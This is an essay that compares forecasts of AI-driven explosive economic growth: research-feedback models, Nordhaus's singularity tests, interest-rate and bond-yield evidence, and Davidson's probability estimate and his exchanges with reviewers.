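GATE's results are scenarios. Users can change each input within a range, or set all inputs to their 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile values. The chance that every input is at or below its 5th percentile is much lower than one in twenty. If just two inputs are independent, the chance that both are that low is one in 400. The extreme presets help users explore what the model can do, but their results don't mark the ends of a 90% range for growth.

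Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also use scenarios in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI means AI that can do any task a person can. Their model links automation to the growth of computing, as Davidson's model and GATE do, but they choose AGI's arrival date in advance. It arrives after 20 years in one scenario and after five in another, and they calculate what happens to output and wages in each. They do not estimate how likely each date is, so a forecaster would have to weight the scenarios to get a probability of explosive growth, perhaps using experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

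In GATE, the date when growth speeds up depends most directly on how much computation full automation takes, how wide the FLOP gap is and how fast effective compute can grow. The evidence for these inputs is thin, and running more simulations wouldn't make them less uncertain. For example, the paper gives three rough estimates of the factor by which AI software could become more efficient: about 10^10 from an image-recognition example, about 10^12 from a comparison with human learning, and 10^4 from extending the past decade's progress. The model's default is 10^4, although the text explaining the choice lists 10^5.

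### How strong the feedback in AI research is

Work published in 2026 focuses on an earlier step, the effect of AI on AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli asks whether better software alone could keep speeding up AI progress if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed.

His model has two conditions. AI must become cheaper to run fast enough to supply more and more automated research, and it must learn new research tasks fast enough that human work doesn't become the bottleneck. Each condition is a ratio that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, the ratio is

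growth of AI efficiency / growth of research effort

with both rates continuous. Efficiency has improved by about 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold, while research effort has grown by 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold. The ratio is therefore 1.07, barely enough for progress to sustain itself.

Tadepalli measures capability using time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software, and uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much more research work each doubling automates. He then draws 200,000 random combinations of six inputs.

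| Condition | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He chose the distributions to cover the published estimates, which come from different periods and partly from different kinds of AI. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be a serious bottleneck.

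The simulation is more useful for identifying which input matters most. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Both conditions hold in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Dividing them by research effort growth of 0.86 gives ratios from 0.1 to 1.4. The 49% figure therefore depends heavily on how Tadepalli averaged estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

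*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, also separates capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, the paper focuses on directly measuring how AI progress responds to its inputs, rather than deriving the response from a model of research tasks. This approach requires fewer assumptions but makes historical data harder to use. Better measurements of this kind would help more than another simulation with the same inputs.

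### How long each round takes

Even strong feedback takes time, because researchers must train and test each AI system before it can help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Most economic models treat feedback as continuous, so improvements take effect immediately. Ord shows that when rounds take time, AI capability can become infinite at a definite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and the total improvement grows without limit.

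Suppose each round doubles the speed of research, so the next takes half as long. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take four. But if no round can take less than three months, 20 doublings take nearly eight years. If each round needed a new chip factory and took two years, 20 doublings would take 40 years.

Even with a fixed minimum generation time, capability can grow faster than exponentially if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord considers this much more likely than a true singularity because he thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. Growth of 30% doesn't require a singularity, but continuous models could give dates that are too early, including the singularity within six years that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated.

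### From faster AI progress to faster growth of output

None of these estimates of research feedback is a forecast of world output. An AI system can improve enormously in a laboratory before it produces much that people buy, and the number of chips limits how much work it can do outside it.

By *GATE*'s figures, $200 billion buys just under 7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each. If each chip could do the work of one person, a year's purchases would add about 0.2% to the world's 3.6 billion workers. If software became a hundred times as efficient, the same chips could do the work of nearly 700 million people. A software explosion could therefore raise output quickly without many new chips, so efficiency matters for world growth as well as for AI research.

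But extra digital workers help only with tasks that AI can do. GATE ranks tasks only by how much computation they take and doesn't distinguish office work from physical work, where AI has progressed more slowly. If AI could do half of all tasks, mostly those done at a computer, and people still did the rest, even unlimited digital workers would raise output only about threefold at GATE's default settings, before capital adjusted. Spread over five years, that would average about 26% growth a year, and growth would then slow unless robots or new kinds of AI took over more of the work. A simulation that forecasts world output from faster AI progress therefore also needs distributions for how soon machines can do physical work and how quickly companies can build those machines.

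## Testing the forecasts against current data and interest rates

If growth is going to reach 30% a year within a few decades, some economic statistics should start to change well beforehand. Long-term interest rates should also rise if investors expect this growth. Neither shows clear signs of an approaching explosion, but one could be less than twenty years away without showing up in either.

### Nordhaus's tests

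The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which he had circulated in draft since 2015. He defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, lower than Davidson's threshold of 30%.

His model has two inputs, labor *L* and information capital *K*, such as computers and software. Technology, *A*, improves only the capital. Output then grows at

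growth of *Y* = *α* × (growth of *A* + growth of *K*) + (1 − *α*) × growth of *L*

where *α* is capital's share of income. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, *α* rises towards 1 as machines become better and more numerous, and growth keeps speeding up. For example, suppose capital's share is 80%, machines improve by 10% a year, their number grows by 15% and the workforce stays constant. Output then grows by 0.8 × 25%, or 20% a year.

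Nordhaus simulated this economy with a constant workforce, machines that improve by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share passes 80%, and after about 70 years it exceeds the range of his chart. Wages also rise rapidly, although workers receive a shrinking share of income.

The model therefore predicts several changes that should be visible before growth takes off. The table gives the US results from the January 2017 version of Nordhaus's paper.

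| What should happen | What the data show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, well below the 1950s peak | Fails |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passes |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output has slowly fallen | Fails |
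| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Passes |
| Industries outside information technology show hidden productivity gains | No broad gains | Fails |

Nordhaus extended the trend in a straight line for the two tests that pass. Capital's share, at roughly 40% and rising by 0.47 points a year, would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of the capital stock. Davidson counts seven tests in the published version; five fail and two again point to about 2100. According to a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one of the failures is that wage growth has slowed when it should have sped up.

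The extrapolated dates depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which Nordhaus could not estimate precisely. For capital's share of income to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's income to labor's has to rise sixfold. Effective capital is the quantity of machines multiplied by their quality, and the amount per worker would have to grow 7,800-fold with an elasticity of 1.25, but only 36-fold with an elasticity of 2. If it grew by 20% a year, capital's share would reach 80% after 49 years at the lower elasticity and after 20 at the higher one. AI that could replace workers would raise the elasticity, so extrapolating past data in a straight line could greatly overstate the time left.

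### What has changed since 2015

Nordhaus's data end in 2014 and 2015, before the current generation of AI. Total output has still not accelerated, and the world economy grew by only 2.7% in 2025. US productivity growth rose somewhat in 2024 and 2025 but stayed within the range of earlier booms.

Capital's share is also far below what a steady rise to an early explosion would require. Rising steadily from 40% in 2015 to 80% in 2040 would mean gaining 1.6 points a year, more than three times the trend Nordhaus found, and reaching about 58% by 2026. American workers still receive more than half of what businesses produce, which leaves less than half for capital. Capital's share could still reach 80% by 2040 if its growth accelerated, but nearly all of the increase would have to come in the next 14 years.

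Davidson took Nordhaus's results as a reason to lower his probability of explosive growth by 2040, but they hardly changed his view of 2050–2100. That seems fair, because the tests could detect an economy already moving towards the singularity in Nordhaus's model, but they provide little evidence about a technology that barely shows up in the statistics yet. One commenter in the forum discussion says Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model that makes strong assumptions about technological change, but still counts the results as evidence against a singularity soon.

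### A small sector that grows very fast

The whole economy can grow at an ordinary rate while a small part of it grows very fast. Davidson points out that manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution noticeably affected total output. In 2021 he suggested that machine learning might be a similar early sign, citing a forecast that the deep learning market would grow by 42% a year between 2017 and 2023. But he acknowledges that many small sectors grow quickly for a while and never affect total growth.

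Suppose an AI sector accounts for 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each one's share of output.

| Years from now | AI sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 15% |
| 5 | 22% | 24% |
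| 6 | 35% | 37% |
| 7 | 51% | 53% |

The sector makes up half of output after just under seven years. Growth passes 30% shortly before that, but it is only 4% in the first year, which would look like an ordinary good year. If the sector had started at 0.1% of output, it would have taken another three and a half years to reach 1%, adding less than one percentage point to growth in each of those years.

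The example assumes that customers will buy twice as much from the sector each year even if its price stays the same relative to other prices. Normally, sellers have to cut the price to sell more. If every 1% cut in price raises sales by about 1%, doubling the quantity means halving the price. Spending on the sector then stays the same, and its share of the economy shrinks as everything else grows. If demand is twice as responsive, the price falls by 29% a year and spending rises by 41%, so the sector takes more than 14 years to reach half of output.

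Experience with computing doesn't support the assumption of a steady price. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but computing never came to dominate spending. He also compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which reduced growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six categories related to information technology did gain share as they became cheaper, but a separate analysis did not consistently show that demand for them was responsive enough to price to explain the gain.

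If businesses could buy AI in place of labor, spending on AI could grow for many years even as its price fell. To keep doubling, the AI sector would also need enough chips and electricity. It can draw these from the rest of the economy while it is small, but not once it makes up half of output.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Interest rates could give an earlier warning than output because they reflect what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that markets could help forecast the arrival of transformative AI. People who expect to be ten times richer in twenty years have little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing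 to lend.

The standard equation for this is

real interest rate = *θ* + *p* + *γ* × *g* − ½ × *γ*² × *v*

Here *θ* measures impatience, *p* is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The last term, where *v* is the variance of growth, lowers the rate because people save more when growth is uncertain.

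This example sets *θ* to 1% and *γ* to 1, and ignores extinction and uncertainty. If people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If they expect 30%, which is a continuous rate of 26%, the real rate is 27%. With *γ* at 2, the real rates are 5% and 53%.

Investors are unlikely to be certain of an explosion, and their uncertainty matters more than the equation implies. Suppose they think consumption will grow by 2% a year for twenty years, and then by either 2% or 30% a year for the next ten. The table shows the yield on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, with *θ* at 1% and *γ* at 1.

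| Chance of the explosion | Real yield on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 11.1% |

A bond's price reflects the average value investors would place on its payment across possible futures. After a growth explosion, people would be so rich that the payment would mean little to them, so the price depends almost entirely on the futures without an explosion. Even if the payment were worth nothing after an explosion, a 10% chance of one would raise the yield by only 0.35 percentage points.

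Long-term American real yields stayed between about 1% and 3% from late 2022 to the end of 2025. In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues described real rates for 30 to 50 years as low and gave two possible explanations: either transformative AI is unlikely within that time, or markets radically underestimate how soon it will come. The table suggests that investors could also be giving an explosion within twenty years a modest chance. Yields at this level are hard to reconcile with investors thinking it more likely than not, but a 10% chance would change yields by only a third of a point. A change that small is easy to miss among other influences on bond yields, such as government borrowing, central bank policy and demand from pension funds.

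### Why markets might not reflect such beliefs

Even if some traders expect explosive growth, they may be too few to move the market, and it is hard for them to profit from their belief. A trader could make a large profit by betting against long-term bonds, since the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond falls by 58% if its yield rises from 2.5% to 5.5%. But the profit comes only when other investors change their minds. If that takes fifteen years, the trader has to pay to hold the position until then. If it happens only as extreme abundance or extinction arrives, the profit is worth little.

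The link between growth and interest rates is also weaker in the data than in the equation. Earlier studies found a modest or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues find a positive one across countries, using medium-term real rates. It holds both for the growth that forecasters expected and for the growth that followed.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The kind of growth does matter for the argument, because each extra dollar means less to people if they just have more of the same goods. If growth brings new goods that they want to buy, an extra dollar can stay as valuable to them as before, so they still have a reason to save. Some models with a growing variety of goods therefore combine faster growth with flat or falling real rates.

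### Bond yields around AI releases

A more direct test is how bonds respond to news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, measured yields on US government bonds around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. To see whether chance could explain the results, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and repeated the calculation for each set.

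Bond yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had raised expected growth. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outside experts had early access to the models.

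Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their forecast date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and did not change significantly around the other 13. The table gives the probability of results at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

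| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Date for general AI moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Date for general AI moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks from the smallest of these numbers. Windows of 30 trading days on either side of 30 releases total 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800, so most days fall into several windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the effects, which fully solves the problem only if bonds respond similarly to every release and the effects of overlapping releases add together. If certain combinations of two or three releases are left out, yields still fall, but the fall is no longer statistically significant.

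### What falling yields could mean

Taken literally, with *γ* at 2, the interest-rate equation implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of expected growth or 2.9 points of annual probability. A loss of 1.5 points would wipe out most of the usual 2% growth in income per person, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions restrictive, so they look at other explanations.

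In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Kung, Lustig and Paron doubt that falling yields mean lower expected growth. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should also fall when companies release new AI models, but Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change. The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests another possibility, that AI pushes rates down by enriching wealthy people, who save much of what they gain.

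In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero (Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may gain little or lose income, so they want to save more even though the economy is booming.

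None of these accounts clearly explains why yields fall on good news about AI progress but don't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest the "bad" releases may have been only less good, since on average they still slightly raised Metaculus forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040. Whether a model's weights are public may also matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an early version of the study, found that yields fell when companies kept a model's weights private but rose when they published them.

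Corporate investment gives a different signal from bonds. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter, which infers from technology companies' spending on AI and from industry forecasts that expected growth is high, though very uncertain. Those companies could be wrong, but their spending makes it harder to interpret low bond yields as a shared belief that AI will change little. And if Maresca's model is roughly right, growth could speed up a great deal without long-term yields rising first.

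## Comparing the forecasts and combining them into one probability

Roodman's model gives a 90% chance of explosive growth by 2065, while a bell curve fitted to economists' answers puts the chance of 30% growth at around 10^−140. Part of this gap is a real disagreement about AI and growth. The rest arises because the forecasts describe different events, with some covering growth in a single year and others average growth over the whole century.

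### The forecasts side by side

The last column of the table compares each forecast with the same event, world growth above 30% in at least one year before 2100. Where a result has three values, they are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

| Forecast | Event | Region and period | Assumes advanced AI? | Result | Directly comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | First year above 30% | World, no end date | No | 2034 / 2043 / 2065 | Yes |
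| Growth multiplier model | First year above 30% | World, no end date | No | 2036 / 2093 / not reached | Yes |
| Davidson's own judgment | Income per person grows above 30% for over ten years | World, starting before 2100 | No, includes the chance of AI | About 30% | Roughly, but stricter |
| Cotra | AI that drives growth to 20–30% | World | No, forecasts its arrival | 50% by 2050, 80% by 2100 | Roughly, but lower threshold |
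| Erdil and Besiroglu | A year above 30%, excluding recoveries | World, this century | Yes | 33–66% | No, conditional on AI |
| Christensen and colleagues | Average growth in income per person | World, to 2100 | No | 0.6% / 2.1% / 3.5% a year | No, an average |
| Müller and colleagues | Average growth in income per person | 113 countries, 100 years | No | Median 2.0% a year | No, an average |
| Rennert and colleagues | Long-run growth in income per person | Developed countries, to 2300 | No | 1% chance above 4.4% a year | No, an average |
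| Nordhaus | Growth above 20% | United States | No | About 2100 on one trend | No, no probability |
| Hanson | Economy doubles within weeks | World, within a century or so | No | Next era of growth | No, no probability |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Infinite income | United States | Yes, fast automation | About 2060 | No, no probability |
| GATE, default path | Yearly growth | World | Yes | 23% in 2027 | No, no probability |

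Only the first two forecasts give dates for this exact event. Under Roodman's model, it is almost certain by 2100, and under the growth multiplier model, it is slightly more likely than not.

Davidson's 30% growth threshold refers to income per person, which matters little because the world's population is growing by less than 1% a year. The ten-year requirement matters more, because a five-year burst would count as explosive growth in most of the other forecasts but not in Davidson's. The requirement can't be applied to Roodman's smooth curve, where output becomes infinite about six years after growth passes 30%.

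According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, Erdil and Besiroglu ask what happens to growth once advanced AI is in wide use. Their 33–66% probability of explosive growth therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that such AI arrives. Davidson estimates that chance at 45% by 2080, which gives a combined probability of 15–30%.

### An explosion late in the century

Davidson says of the statistical forecasts that explosive growth would be more than 25 standard deviations above the mean. This figure compares a forecast of average growth with a century in which growth averages 30%, but an economy could instead grow normally for most of the century and explosively near the end.

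Suppose income per person grows by 2% a year for 80 years and by 30% a year for the next ten. The first period multiplies income by 4.9 and the second by 13.8, for a total of 67. The constant growth rate with the same result over 90 years is

67^(1/90) − 1 = 4.8% a year

The normal curve fitted to the Christensen survey has a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. An average of 4.8% is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of an average at least that high is 0.7% under this curve. The table shows the same calculation for other paths.

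| Path over 90 years | Average growth | Standard deviations above the mean | Chance of at least this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% throughout | 30% | 25 | Practically zero |
| 60 years at 2%, then 30 at 30% | 10.6% | 7.6 | Practically zero |
| 80 years at 2%, then 10 at 30% | 4.8% | 2.4 | 0.7% |
| 80 years at 1%, then 10 at 30% | 3.9% | 1.6 | 5% |
| 85 years at 2%, then 5 at 30% | 3.4% | 1.2 | 12% |
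| 89 years at 2%, then 1 at 30% | 2.3% | 0.2 | 42% |

The last column does not give the probability of an explosion, because steady growth of 5% would also produce an average above 4.8%. It does show that the survey can't distinguish a short, late explosion from an ordinary century with somewhat faster growth. The survey is strong evidence only against an explosion that starts early and lasts for decades.

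The result also depends on the width of the curve. Davidson cites research showing that people's 10–90% ranges are typically much too narrow, and that warning them helps only a little. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the chance of averaging at least 4.8% would rise from 0.7% to 11%. The experts' answers still give no sign that they expected an explosion, but they ruled one out much less firmly than 25 standard deviations implies.

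### How Davidson gets to 30%

Davidson's headline estimate is a probability of at least 10% that AI will drive explosive growth this century. He got this by multiplying two rough lower limits: a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. A fuller calculation in an appendix to his 2021 report gives about 30%.

Davidson starts the calculation by assuming that an explosion would need a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top-quality human worker could do remotely. He expects such AI to develop the necessary robots quickly. The AI has to arrive by 2080, because growth might then take a couple of decades to reach 30%.

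For the chance of a virtual worker by 2080, he averages three sources. The first is Cotra's study of when the computing power to train such AI will become affordable. Her best guess is 70%, but he prefers 50%. The second is a 2017 survey of AI researchers, which he reads as 45%. The third, his own earlier report based on historical analogies, gives 15%. He gives Cotra's method most of the weight:

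0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%

He rounds this to 45%. Next he estimates the chance that a virtual worker would lead to explosive growth. He puts 80% weight on theories in which growth ultimately comes from new ideas, and the rest on theories in which it comes from accumulating machines or skills. Most idea-based theories predict an explosion once AI can replace workers. Several of the others do too, so he raises the 80% to 90%. He then lowers it back to 80%, because all these models might fail in an economy that no longer needs human labor. Finally, he allows a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck prevents the explosion:

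0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

If AI doesn't reach this level in time, he still gives explosive growth a 2% chance, for example through computer emulations of human brains. The total is

0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 2% = 28%

The most likely outcome in his forecast is a slowdown. He gives about 40% to growth in income per person below 1.5% a year, 25% to growth between 1.5% and 5%, and 8% to at least twenty years above 5% without an explosion. All his probabilities add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounds them, and he assumes that civilization doesn't collapse.

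Davidson says that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth at 15% or 60%, and that the only robust conclusion is that it is above 10%.

### How much each step matters

The arrival estimate depends heavily on the weights given to the three sources. Relying only on his own report would lower the probability of explosive growth from 28% to 11%, while relying only on Cotra's best guess would raise it to 43%. The survey's 45% is not a firm middle estimate, because it averages AI researchers' answers to two versions of nearly the same question. They gave full automation by 2080 a chance of about 60% in one version and 30% in the other.

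When he multiplies Cotra's estimate by 60%, he may also be discounting for the same uncertainty twice. She defines transformative AI by its effect on growth, so her probability, taken literally, already includes the explosion. But her method estimates when people can afford to train the AI, not what happens to output afterwards, so he can reasonably treat her estimate as a forecast of when the AI will arrive.

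The 60% is harder to defend. Davidson says he did very little research on unforeseen bottlenecks, and elsewhere he says only that the chance that one would prevent 30% growth is below 50%. If that chance were 50%, the probability of explosive growth would fall to 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu, who later examined nine objections separately, thought an explosion was about as likely as not given the necessary AI. Replacing Davidson's 60% with 50% gives a total of 24%. If their nine objections were independent, the total would be about 12%.

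Errors could go the other way too. Davidson says he would have put the chance of an explosion given a virtual worker at about 75% if he had estimated it without splitting it into parts.

The 2080 cut-off excludes arrival in 2081 and treats arrival in 2079 the same as arrival in 2035, even though an earlier arrival leaves more time for growth to speed up. Davidson expects a virtual worker to cause explosive growth within years, which would make his cut-off cautious. But in the simple growth equations, even nearly full automation takes about 50 years to raise growth from 3% to 30% unless growth jumps at the start. Allowing twenty years is therefore cautious only if machines can replace workers quickly and on a large scale.

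### What ignorance can justify

Davidson also makes an argument that doesn't depend on trusting any growth model. Growth has sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years, and economists disagree about why. Someone who distrusts every explanation of that acceleration has no good reason to be confident that it won't happen again. Ruling out explosive growth requires rejecting every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do without knowing why growth sped up in the past.

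The argument works against extreme confidence, such as a probability of 10^−140, but it can't be used to choose between 1% and 40%. The steady growth of the past 150 years is also partly unexplained, so ignorance is equally a reason not to expect that growth to end. Korinek, who reviewed the report, wanted significant weight on the possibility that neither pattern continues. He used an example from biology to warn that such patterns can end without anyone having understood them. Organisms stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew to the size of dinosaurs, and anyone who had extrapolated that trend would expect animals tall enough to touch the moon by now.

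The argument also barely affects Davidson's final number. The 2% probability he gives to an explosion without advanced AI is the closest to one based on ignorance alone, and it contributes about one percentage point of the 28%. He considers 5–10% reasonable as well, and using that instead of 2% would add only two to four more percentage points.

Most of the 20% chance that AI has no tendency to cause an explosion also reflects ignorance, because it covers the case where no existing theory describes such an economy. Davidson assumes that growth doesn't explode in this case, but by his own argument some chance of an explosion should remain. Setting that chance at one in five would add nearly two percentage points to the total. The argument from ignorance is therefore a reason to consider the other evidence, but the total comes almost entirely from specific beliefs about AI and growth.

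### The exchange with Benjamin Jones

Davidson asked economists to review drafts of the report and published several of the reviews. The most detailed criticism is from Benjamin Jones, one of the economists behind the task model of automation. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, he praises the report's balance but considers 30% growth "very unlikely", without giving a probability.

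Jones first objects to the argument that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and could do so again. If earlier growth was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and Jones asks whether that would make 300% growth plausible too. If earlier growth was zero, the ratio is infinite. The increase in percentage points is much less sensitive to the ancient data. It is about three points, which gives no precedent for the rise of nearly thirty needed to reach 30%.

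Davidson replies by imagining two economists debating in 1600, after growth has risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. One says another tenfold rise is possible. The other answers that history shows a rise of only about 0.3 percentage points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years is absurd. The first turned out to be right. Davidson also suggests using only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which would exclude ratios based on arbitrarily slow growth.

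The reply shows that Jones's reasoning would once have failed, but the year is chosen with hindsight. In the 1960s, when world growth was about 5%, the same tenfold argument would have implied that 50% growth was conceivable, but growth then fell. One success and one failure don't show how often the argument works. Jones is right that the ratio provides little support for a particular probability, and Davidson accepts that he should rely on it less.

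Jones's second objection is to the scale of the change. After 25 years of 30% growth, people would be roughly 1,000 times richer (more precisely, about 700). American income per person today is only about 100 times what people need to survive, so the increase would be several times all past gains in living standards. Davidson points out that much early progress went into supporting more people, and that ten years of such growth would be comparable to the past century's progress. Jones partly accepts this, and finds a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, more plausible than a much longer one.

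That concession narrows the disagreement. Jones and Davidson could agree about how much AI would raise output and still give different probabilities, because one is considering a burst of growth and the other growth that lasts. Davidson's event requires just over a decade of rapid growth, which is close to the limit of what Jones finds more plausible.

### Fifty per cent or fourfold

Their clearest numerical disagreement is about bottlenecks. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks, while people do the other half as before. Jones says that with the usual assumptions, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculates a fourfold increase. In the standard equation, with all tasks equally important, the increase is

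(½)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson uses two-thirds, which makes ρ equal to −½ and gives 4. Getting Jones's 50% requires an elasticity of about 0.37.

Both figures assume that workers stay in their old tasks. If everyone whose work AI takes over moves to the half of tasks that remain, labor there doubles and so does output. Jones's 1.5-fold increase becomes threefold, and Davidson's fourfold increase becomes eightfold. If all displaced workers moved, output would at least double however strong the bottlenecks were, so Jones's 50% looks too low as an estimate of the eventual gain. It could still be right for the first few years, while those workers retrain.

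| Increase in output | Time it would last at 30% growth |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 4 times | 5.3 years |
| 8 times | 7.9 years |

Every increase in the table is large enough for a year of explosive growth if it happens quickly, but none could sustain that growth for more than ten years. To meet Davidson's own definition, AI would have to go on to automate the remaining tasks or create new products that people value highly. He suggests that AI could design robots for physical work or invent treatments that greatly extend life. His case therefore depends on continued automation, so the fourfold figure alone doesn't rebut Jones's objection.

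Davidson and Jones also disagree about whether the forecast should cover the world economy or only the technological frontier. Davidson notes that raising everyone's consumption to $1 million a year would increase average income about a hundredfold, enough for nearly 18 years of 30% growth without radically new goods. Jones replies that he thought the report was about the frontier. He adds that poor countries already have access to better technology than they use, and that AI would have to overcome problems such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights. Davidson answers that a shortage of skilled labor also keeps countries poor, and AI could relieve it directly. Catch-up growth in poor countries belongs in a forecast for the world but not in one for the United States.

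### Other reviewers

Another reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in GWP at about zero even if AI could do every task. He gave explosive growth in productivity about 20%. The estimates differed because he thought people who became rich so quickly might work less, invest less and spend more on things valued for being slow to make, such as handmade clothes. Davidson replied that robots could keep production growing while people worked less, and that people might want almost unlimited improvements in their health. The reviewer accepted that demand for better health might not run out.

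A third reviewer found Davidson's assessment quite reasonable and considered a few decades of explosive growth conceivable. The reviewer calculated that at 30% annual growth, average income would take about 46 years to reach $4 billion a year, a rough guess at the most a person could consume. A limit that distant would hardly prevent explosive growth from starting, though it could eventually end it.

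Korinek imagines a different scenario, in which people and AI systems live on two islands that trade with each other. The AI island's economy nearly doubles every year, but its services make up only a small part of what people consume, so human GDP grows slowly. People also have to pay more for energy every year, which offsets part of the benefit. Korinek calls this kind of take-off one of his central scenarios. If it happened, AI would transform the world, but Davidson's forecast of explosive GWP growth would be wrong.

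In a later online discussion, Davidson acknowledged that two of the reviewers gave explosive growth much lower probabilities than he did, but said he still disagreed with them.

### Updating the chance that AI arrives

AI has advanced a lot since 2021, and someone making Davidson's calculation today might put the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 well above 45%. The table uses 80% and 95% as illustrations. The event is still more than ten years of growth above 30% in world income per person, starting before 2100. Every figure includes the 2% chance of an explosion if the AI doesn't arrive.

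| Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 | 1% chance it causes an explosion | 5% | One in three | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2% | 3% | 16% | 28% |
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 27% | 48% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 32% | 57% |

Raising the probability that advanced AI arrives from 45% to 95% at most roughly doubles the probability of explosive growth. The increase is eight- to twelvefold if the chance of an explosion given such AI rises from 5% to 60%. Arrival is already likely, so disagreement about it can't change the combined probability much.

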